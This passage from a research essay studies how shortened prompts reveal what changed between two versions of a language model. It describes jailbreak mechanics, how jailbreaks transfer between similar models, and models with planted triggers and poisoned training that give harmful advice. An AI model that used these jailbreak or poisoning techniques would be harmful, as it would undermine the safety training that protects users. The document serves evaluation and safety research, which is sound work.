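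Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, look for the cause of a jailbreak's success inside the model instead of in the text. Their method, LOCA, takes a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that the model answers. It then searches for a small set of changes to the model's internal representation of the jailbreak that makes the model refuse again.

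Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks these lists down into directions, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept, such as a request for computer code. LOCA works on one layer at a time:

1. It pairs each token of the jailbreak with a token of the refused request, repeating or skipping tokens so that the lengths match.
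2. For every token and every direction, it estimates the effect of copying the value along that direction from the refused request. The aim is to make the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply resemble those for the refused request.
3. It makes the change with the best estimate. If *h* is the jailbreak token's list of numbers, *h*₀ its partner's and *v* a direction of length 1, then *h* becomes *h* + *v*(*v*ᵀ*h*₀ − *v*ᵀ*h*).
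4. It recalculates the estimates, because each change can alter the effect of the next, and returns to step 2.

Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on four chat models, allowing up to 20 changes:

| Model | Where the changes restored refusal | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | early layers | 6–8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | layer 36 onwards | 9 |
| Qwen-3-8B | layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | layer 10 | 12 |

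Two earlier methods, which choose all their changes at once, usually failed to restore refusal even with 20.

One example was a long role-play jailbreak that asked Llama how to acquire firearms illegally. At a middle layer, two changes were enough, one strengthening a direction that responds to harmful requests and one weakening a direction that responds to requests for code. An earlier layer required five, which were harder to interpret. The last of the five strengthened a direction associated with harmless questions, which ought to make a refusal less likely.

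LOCA makes these internal changes to stop a jailbreak without altering the prompt, whereas a reducer shortens the prompt while keeping the jailbreak working. Because LOCA's changes alter the model's behavior, they are closer to the small edits that Ross and colleagues used to reverse a classifier's output.

In Llama's middle layers, the tokens that LOCA changed were mostly punctuation and the formatting tokens that follow every user's message. By that stage, these positions hold information from the whole prompt, so a change at a full stop doesn't mean that the full stop itself matters. Pairing the request's tokens at random in step 1 worked just as well, which also suggests that the result doesn't depend on matching particular words.

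"Minimal" also has a looser meaning here than in delta debugging. LOCA only adds changes and never removes them, so its result may not be 1-minimal. Running ddmin on the six or so changes would check this with few tests. Another weakness is that LOCA identifies a refusal by the first token of the reply. In 10% of the Llama pairs and 5.5% of the Gemma-2 pairs, the refusal and the harmful answer start with the same word. LOCA still outperformed the earlier methods in a check of complete replies to 50 Llama prompts.

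LOCA compares two prompts on one model. To use it to study an update, a developer would have to keep the prompt the same and copy values from one version of the model into the other, which makes sense only if a direction represents the same thing in both versions.

### Why some jailbreaks work on several models

Different models seem to share some internal structure, and this affects which jailbreaks work on them. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and collected ten replies to each prompt from each model. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how fully it answered the harmful request. A prompt's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest score.

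Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how similar two models are. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represents most similarly, and calculated how much the two sets overlap. They then tested how well a jailbreak prompt's strength on one model predicts whether it succeeds on the other.

No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

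To make models more similar, they also trained one model in each of three pairs on the other's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with some of its own refusals to preserve its safety training. In one pair, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model then worked better on the model it had imitated, both for the fixed set of prompts and for new suffixes optimized on the trained model.

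Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit representations that models share, not quirks of one model. This is consistent with suffixes being fragile, because a string could work on several similar models and still fail on all of them after a few character changes. Success on a second model is therefore weak evidence that a minimized text is robust to rewording.

Two successive versions of a model are probably more alike than most of these pairs. A jailbreak that works strongly on the old version should therefore usually work on the new one, and it would be notable if it didn't. A jailbreak that worked only occasionally could fail on the new version by chance. The average score is more useful here than the highest score, which is the same whether one reply in ten is harmful or all ten are. The training experiment also suggests that updating a model on harmless text could change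 which jailbreaks work, so a jailbreak that stops working doesn't prove that the developer changed the safety training.

### Where the comparison with updates breaks down

The landlord wrote his prompt to get a letter and happened to expose a difference between the versions, whereas a search program writes a suffix to get one outcome, usually from one model. According to Robey and colleagues, a standard search uses about 256,000 queries to produce a single suffix. A program that tries that many strings can find one that works only because of an accidental combination of characters, and changing any part of that string is likely to make it fail.

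Ordinary differences between versions are therefore probably less fragile than the suffix results suggest. Readable jailbreaks are a closer comparison, but people and programs also select those for success. Harmless prompts that a model refuses, which Zhou and colleagues reduced with DDOR, are closer still, but they also involve only one model at a time.

Reducing a prompt involves some selection among candidate prompts. Deleting single words involves more selection than deleting sentences because the reducer tries more candidates. A loop that proposed thousands of rewrites without checking that they kept the prompt's meaning would be much like the search that produces an adversarial suffix.

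## Does a minimal trigger reveal the changed property or only a surface feature?

The landlord's 19-word prompt makes the two versions behave differently, but the cause could be a changed property or a surface feature. The new version may no longer help landlords lock tenants out over unpaid rent, a general change that would also affect requests worded quite differently. Or it may only respond more cautiously to the word "locks", in which case the difference would disappear if the landlord made the same threat in other words. A developer who reads the prompt will probably conclude that the general property changed.

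One reason to trust the shortened prompt is that it comes from experiments. The reducer removed the text about the bakery, ran both versions and found the same difference, so that text isn't needed to produce it. Reading the two replies to the full prompt couldn't show this. Sometimes the remaining text is specific enough to act on. Amazon's engineers used three paragraphs out of 502 to find a faulty instruction, and the error stopped when they changed it.

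A minimal trigger may reflect a surface feature rather than the changed property, because these experiments show only that the text is enough to make the two versions behave differently. Many other texts would be enough too, and the reducer found this one because of the prompt it started from and the order in which it made cuts. A search that tries enough candidates can also end on a text that works by accident, like a machine-optimized jailbreak suffix.

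The second argument is logically correct, and research on silent changes to hosted models shows how little a short text may mean.

### A single letter can separate two versions

To detect silent changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent hosted models the prompt "x" and requested one token in reply. Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the likeliest next tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the method averages them over several requests. If āᵢ is the average for token *i*, the distance between an earlier and a later period is

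*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |āᵢ(later) − āᵢ(earlier)|

where *n* is the number of tokens that appear in either period. A jump in *S* far beyond its usual level suggests a change.

In tests on five small open models, Chauvin and colleagues' method detected changes as small as a single step of extra training. Prompts of up to 33 tokens did only about 1% better than the one-character prompt "x". The researchers then monitored 189 services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and the others wouldn't give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it doesn't show what a new model does differently.

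A later method works without log probabilities because it chooses its prompts more carefully. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use border inputs, prompts on which two tokens tie for the most probable start of the reply. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model's scores for them differ by *d*. At temperature τ, the first token then has probability

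*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*/τ))

At a tie, *p* changes at a rate of 1/(4τ) as *d* changes, which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. A tiny change in the weights can then turn an even split into the same token every time. Away from a tie, the rate falls to zero as the temperature does, and a small change in the weights does not change the reply.

Border inputs are common. Chauvin and colleagues sent up to 2,000 one-token prompts, three times each, to 131 services and found at least one border input on 78% of them. In a separate trial on 53 services, they detected eight changes in 23 days. One of these changes, the replacement of one Mistral model with another, also appears in a provider's public log.

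A reducer that accepts any difference could easily stop at such a text. Requiring a named behaviour rules out "x", since neither version declines it, but it doesn't rule out a prompt that both versions are about as likely to decline as to answer by writing the letter. Suppose an update makes the new version slightly more cautious overall, multiplying its odds of declining any request by 2.25. If the old version declines a prompt 1% of the time, the new one declines it about 2% of the time, but a rate of 40% rises to 60%. Requiring a wide margin protects well against this, because a gap of 50 percentage points requires the odds to rise at least ninefold, as they do between 25% and 75%.

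### Slippage in compiler testing

Even a large difference in behavior on a shortened prompt may not be the difference the original prompt revealed. This problem, called slippage, is familiar to people who test compilers by comparing them. Suppose a C program prints different numbers when built with two different compilers. If the program is valid, one of the compilers has a bug, so a reducer shortens the program while the numbers still differ. Along the way, it deletes the "= 0" from a line that sets a variable to zero. The C standard doesn't define what happens when a program reads a variable that has no value yet, so the numbers may now differ even though neither compiler is at fault. If they do, the oracle accepts the cut because it checks only that the numbers differ, even though the short program no longer demonstrates a bug.

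Engineers shrinking a program that exposes a compiler bug use a second tool to reject versions with undefined behaviour. A filter can similarly reject prompts that have become meaningless. If the bug is a crash, engineers can also require the same error message after every cut. For a refusal, the closest equivalent is to require the same stated reason. If the new version's refusal first cites locking out a tenant and, after a cut, cites turning off his heating, the reducer has probably found a different trigger. This check works only if the refusals include reasons, and those reasons may be inaccurate.

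As another safeguard, the XML tests in Kumbhakern and Gopinath's benchmark also require the two query programs to agree in the repaired releases, so a disagreement with some other cause will usually fail the test. For language models, the equivalent of a repaired release would be a copy that received the whole update except the suspected part. Only the model's developer could make such a copy.

### Why one prompt can have several minimal triggers

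Suppose the landlord had added a ninth sentence: "Also tell him that I am turning off his heating tonight." The late rent (sentence 3) plus either threat (sentence 6 or 9) would then be enough to make the versions behave differently. The prompt would have two minimal triggers, and ddmin would return one. If it tries to delete the early sentences first, it will usually remove the threat about the locks and keep the one about the heating. If it starts with the later sentences, it will usually do the opposite. Two developers could therefore report different causes from the same prompt, and the changed property might be broader than either cause.

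A prompt can have many minimal triggers. For example, if a version declines whenever a prompt contains enough alarming details, and any four of the prompt's eight sentences are enough, the prompt has 70 minimal triggers. This is the most that eight sentences can have under monotonicity.

Removing the trigger just found and reducing the rest, as Zeller and Hildebrandt suggest, doesn't work here. It removes the late rent (sentence 3), and the threat about the heating (sentence 9) is a trigger only in combination with the late rent. It is better to go back to the full prompt and remove one sentence of the trigger at a time. Without sentence 6, the versions still differ, and a second reduction yields sentences 3 and 9. Without sentence 3, the difference disappears. Assuming monotonicity, this means that every minimal trigger in this prompt includes the late rent, which is a stronger finding than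 that one trigger is sufficient. It takes only one test per sentence of the trigger.

### Four checks on a short trigger

The next table lists four proposed ways to test whether a trigger reflects a changed property. "Gap" means the difference between the two versions' rates of declining. The thresholds are suggestions, and the developer should choose final values before collecting any replies.

| Check | What to do | It passes if |
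|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Write 20 versions of the trigger that make the same request, ten of them without any of its main words | the average gap in each group of ten is at least half the trigger's own gap |
| New contexts | Put the trigger, unchanged, into 20 unrelated prompts. Put a harmless text of the same length and form in the same places | the average gap is at least half the original with the trigger, and below 0.1 with the harmless text |
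| Repeated reduction | Reduce ten other prompts that show the difference, each in two random deletion orders | one description fits at least 15 of the 20 results, according to a reader who hasn't seen the first trigger |
| Prediction | State the changed property in one sentence. Have someone who knows only that sentence predict how both versions will behave on 100 unseen prompts | at least 80 predictions are right for both versions, and the sentence does better than its best rival |

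This check depends on counting the paraphrases that fail to make the two models behave differently, so the paraphrases must not be filtered through the oracle first. A rewriting loop discards those failures, so the paraphrases it keeps are weak evidence.

Testing a trigger in new contexts requires a control, because the versions might differ on any abrupt instruction in the middle of another text. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) built such controls in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* for models that switch from English to another language after a certain Latin phrase. For each language, they made ten fake Latin phrases that matched the real one in the number of tokens in each word. In the landlord example, the control could be "My tenant's rent is five weeks late. The letter should say that I will paint the hall on Friday." DDOR's fragments would probably fail the test in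 new contexts, since the model answered about 70% of the new prompts that contained one.

The results of repeated reductions can share a property without matching word for word. One prompt might shrink to late rent and new locks, and another to late rent and a missing front door, but both fit the description "a landlord forces out a tenant who owes rent." Reducing a single prompt in several random deletion orders shows whether it has more than one trigger.

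For the prediction check, the versions should differ on about half of the unseen prompts. If they differed on only 2%, someone who always predicted no difference would be right 98% of the time.

The first two checks are most informative in combination:

| Paraphrases | New contexts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | the versions treat this kind of request differently |
| fail | pass | the new version reacts to the exact wording |
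| pass | fail | the difference depends on what else is in the prompt |
| fail | fail | the trigger works by accident, or the gap was noise |

### "Locks" or unlawful eviction?

In the log of the landlord's run, four of the sixteen tests included the sentence about the locks but not the one about the rent, and the two versions behaved alike in all four. The new version therefore doesn't decline every prompt that contains "locks". It could still be reacting to the combination of "locks" and late rent, whatever the landlord intends.

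To find out, the developer can write prompts that all mention late rent but vary the word and the purpose separately. Suppose there are 20 prompts of each kind and five replies per prompt from each version, which makes 800 replies in total. The rates below are invented:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Old version declines | New version declines | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Locks", unlawful eviction | Write to my tenant: his rent is late and I'm changing the locks. | 4% | 82% | 78 |
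| "Locks", lawful purpose | Write to my tenant: his rent is late, but he has lost his keys, so I'm changing the locks and bringing him a new set. | 1% | 9% | 8 |
| No "locks", unlawful eviction | Write to my tenant: his rent is late and I'm moving his things into the street. | 12% | 74% | 62 |
| No "locks", lawful purpose | Write to my tenant: his rent is late and I'd like to agree on instalments. | 1% | 2% | 1 |

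Changing the purpose from lawful to unlawful widens the gap by 70 points when the word is present and by 61 when it is absent, an average of 65.5. Adding the word widens the gap by 16 points for an unlawful purpose and by 7 for a lawful one, an average of 11.5. At these rates, the new version is reacting mainly to the eviction. If it were reacting to the word, the gap would be wide in the second row and narrow in the third.

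The nine refusals out of 100 behind the smaller effect could all come from just two of the 20 prompts, so the developer should read the refused prompts before concluding that the word matters.

"Unlawful eviction" is still only one description of what the unlawful prompts have in common. Each of the following prompts would get a letter from the new version if it objected only to unlawful evictions, but a refusal if the wider description were correct:

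| Wider description | Prompt that tests it |
|---|---|
| It won't help with any eviction | Write to my tenant: his rent is late, the court has ordered him out, and the bailiffs will change the locks on Friday. |
| It won't help to threaten anyone who owes money | Write to my customer: his bill is late and I'm going to tell his boss. |
| It won't help landlords break the law | Write to my tenant: I'm keeping his deposit even if the flat is spotless. |

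These prompts are useful only if the old version writes the letter, because the developer learns nothing about the update from a prompt where both versions decline to threaten the customer. The reduction supplied none of these descriptions. A person has to come up with them, or a program that compares the versions on many prompts does.

### Starting from many prompts

This approach is called model diffing, and *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares two methods. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, then similar differences are grouped and each group is summarized in a sentence. The second passes the replies through a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are more common in one model's replies. A judge then tests every sentence on 500 new prompts. A sentence's frequency is the share of prompts on which it applies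 to one of the models, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which it applies to the right model.

One of the test models had learned to give risky financial advice. A sentence about harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts). If one prompt in 2,000 concerned a landlord locking out a tenant, a random set of 1,000 prompts would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one.

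The two methods also described the same finding at different levels. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of its replies, compared with 0.7% for the stable version. The first method described this as using tables to organize information, and the second as using pipe and hyphen characters, which draw the tables. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only the second might think that only punctuation had changed. Reduced prompts raise the same problem when their remaining words are a by-product of the changed property.

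*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) adds stricter statistics. Its program sorts prompts into groups by subject and collects replies from both models. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and writes a sentence describing how the models differ. A second language model then scores new replies against that sentence without being told which model wrote them. The program keeps the sentence only if the scores separate the two models. It also corrects for the number of sentences tested, so that on average no more than 5% of those it keeps should be false.

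To test the program, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one of the 35 groups on other subjects produced a sentence that matched the persona, and on average 65% did. The test is fairly easy because an instruction to adopt a persona probably affects more replies than a narrow update would.

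They also compared three pairs of models, each before and after a real modification. The table gives the average number of sentences that passed, out of the number tested. The three sets contain statements about personality and values, openings of texts about people and groups, and questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Modification | Personality and values | People and groups | Misconceptions |
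|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 of 135 | 25.3 of 50 | 12.7 of 15 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 of 135 | 37.3 of 50 | 12.7 of 15 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 | 0.7 of 15 |

One of the edited facts was about Tirana, the capital of Albania. After the edits, the model tended to drift into Albanian and Soviet politics, even when the prompt was about an entertainer. A yes-or-no benchmark had found almost no change in this model. The Harry Potter results also depended heavily on the choice of prompts, since the same modification produced no findings with one set and ten with another.

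Pope and colleagues caution that a sentence can pass without accurately explaining why the models differ. Many of their sentences also combine several differences in tone, style and content, because together they make the models easier to tell apart.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) worked at a much finer level, comparing how well pairs of models predict each word in a collection of about 80 million words. It represented each word by 768 numbers that describe its context and two more for the probabilities that the two models gave it. A sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features then grouped similar cases. Tjuatja and Neubig kept a group if the median difference in probability was above 0.1 or the median ratio was above about 2.7, and a language model labeled each group.

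The method was applied to six models from the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 families. One group consisted of the word "were" in phrases such as "if you were", and another of exclamation marks after emotional statements. The method can find differences between models whose average performance is nearly the same. But it measures how well models predict existing text, not how they reply to prompts, so it wouldn't directly show that a version declines a request.

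A reducer and a diffing method could make up for each other's weaknesses. The landlord's trigger suggests the hypothesis "The new version declines more requests to force out tenants who owe rent." Pope and colleagues' blind test could check this on a few hundred new prompts about tenants, since a random collection would contain hardly any. Conversely, a diffing method might describe the new version as "more cautious and formal in disputes about money". Reducing several of the prompts behind that description would show whether the caution depends on the debt, the threat or the formal tone of the request.

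### Models with a known answer

Studies of real updates can't easily score such methods, because outsiders rarely know exactly what changed. Models with planted behaviours solve this problem.

Gaperon-8B is an open model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during its first training. After a phrase of three Latin words, nine tokens in all, it switches from English to French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, changed the order of the words and measured how often the switch still happened:

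| Order of the three words | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.9% |
| Four other orders | 96.2–96.6% |
| Complete reversal | 69.8% |

Scrambling the nine tokens, which breaks up the words, had a much larger effect. French was then the preferred language for 12% of 100 prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

Here the correct answer is a surface feature. If only the new version had this trigger, a reducer that returned the Latin phrase would have found exactly what changed. The phrase should pass the check with new contexts but fail the paraphrase check, so a developer who discarded every trigger that failed a paraphrase would discard the correct one.

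Kulumba and colleagues didn't test whether two of the three words are enough. If they are, a reducer would return two words, and a strict comparison with the planted phrase would wrongly count that result as a failure. Anyone who uses planted triggers to score reducers should first measure which parts of each trigger are necessary.

The Latin words don't suggest French, so the trigger shows when the versions differ but not what the new one does. The model's internals provide a better clue. Lasnier and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, in Gaperon models of three sizes. They listed the ten heads that matter most for the trigger and the ten that matter most for ordinary text in the language the model switches to. Three to six heads were on both lists, far more than chance would explain. The trigger seems to activate some of the same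 attention heads that the model already uses for French or German.

Training can also teach a model a broader behaviour than its examples show. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) studied eight modified copies of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. One copy was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, and it then gave harmful advice about other matters when a prompt mentioned the sea. A reducer that started from a fish recipe might return "fish recipe", which matches the training examples but misses most of what the model learned. Reducing a second prompt, such as one about sailing, would show that the behaviour extends beyond fish recipes.

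To get models to describe their own hidden behaviour, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a small add-on for each copy, using the copy's weights and training data. They then asked the copy 100 general questions, five times each. A question counted as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the target behaviour. For the copy without a hidden behaviour, the target was a harmless tendency to give thorough answers. The average hit rate was 66%, compared with 39% for an earlier method. But 29% of all answers still described a behaviour the model didn't have, compared with 59% for the earlier method.

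Some of the answers went beyond the training data. One copy had learned only to answer trivia questions wrongly, and a judge classified 420 of its 500 answers as descriptions of a general tendency to say false things. But independent raters agreed with only about 30% of the judge's "general" labels across the study. A developer could use self-reports like these to find descriptions to test, but the reports are too unreliable to confirm one. They also require training data that a customer comparing two released versions doesn't have.

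### The missing experiment

None of these studies shortened a prompt to see whether the result identifies the planted behaviour. An experiment could do this with a small open model:

1. Train an old version on ordinary conversations, and a new version on the same conversations plus examples of a planted change. Train a control version on the ordinary conversations alone, in a different order.
2. Plant twelve changes in six pairs of twins. In each pair, one new version learns a general property and the other learns a surface feature that has the same effect on the starting prompts. For example, one twin declines to help with unlawful evictions, and the other declines any prompt that contains both "rent" and "locks".
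3. Test every new version on unseen prompts to find out what it actually learned. Leave out any pair in which the surface twin has learned the general property too, or the reverse.
4. Shorten 40 prompts per planted change by deleting sentences, by deleting sentences and then clauses, by deleting words, and by deleting sentences and then rewriting. Include the full prompt and a random selection of its sentences for comparison.
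5. Show each result, with replies from both versions, to readers who don't know which change produced it. They choose one of the twelve descriptions and predict how both versions will behave on unseen prompts.

The main score would be how often readers choose the right description from the twelve, where guessing would be right about 8% of the time. A second score would count only the choice between twins, where guessing is right half the time. This second score would directly measure whether a short trigger lets readers distinguish a changed property from a surface feature. Running the control version on each result would give an estimate of slippage by showing how often the versions differ for reasons unrelated to the planted change.

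On the landlord's prompt, sentence deletion should return the same two sentences for both twins, so readers would have to guess which twin they were looking at. Word deletion might do better, since "rent locks" should be enough to trigger one twin and probably not the other. Also giving half of the readers the results of the paraphrase and context checks would show how much those checks add.

Twelve planted changes with 40 prompts each give 480 prompts to shorten. If they resemble the landlord's prompt, sentence deletion would take about 86,000 replies and word deletion about 340,000, which is practical on a small model. A larger budget would be better spent on more planted changes than on more prompts per change, because 40 prompts that expose the same change are likely to give similar results.
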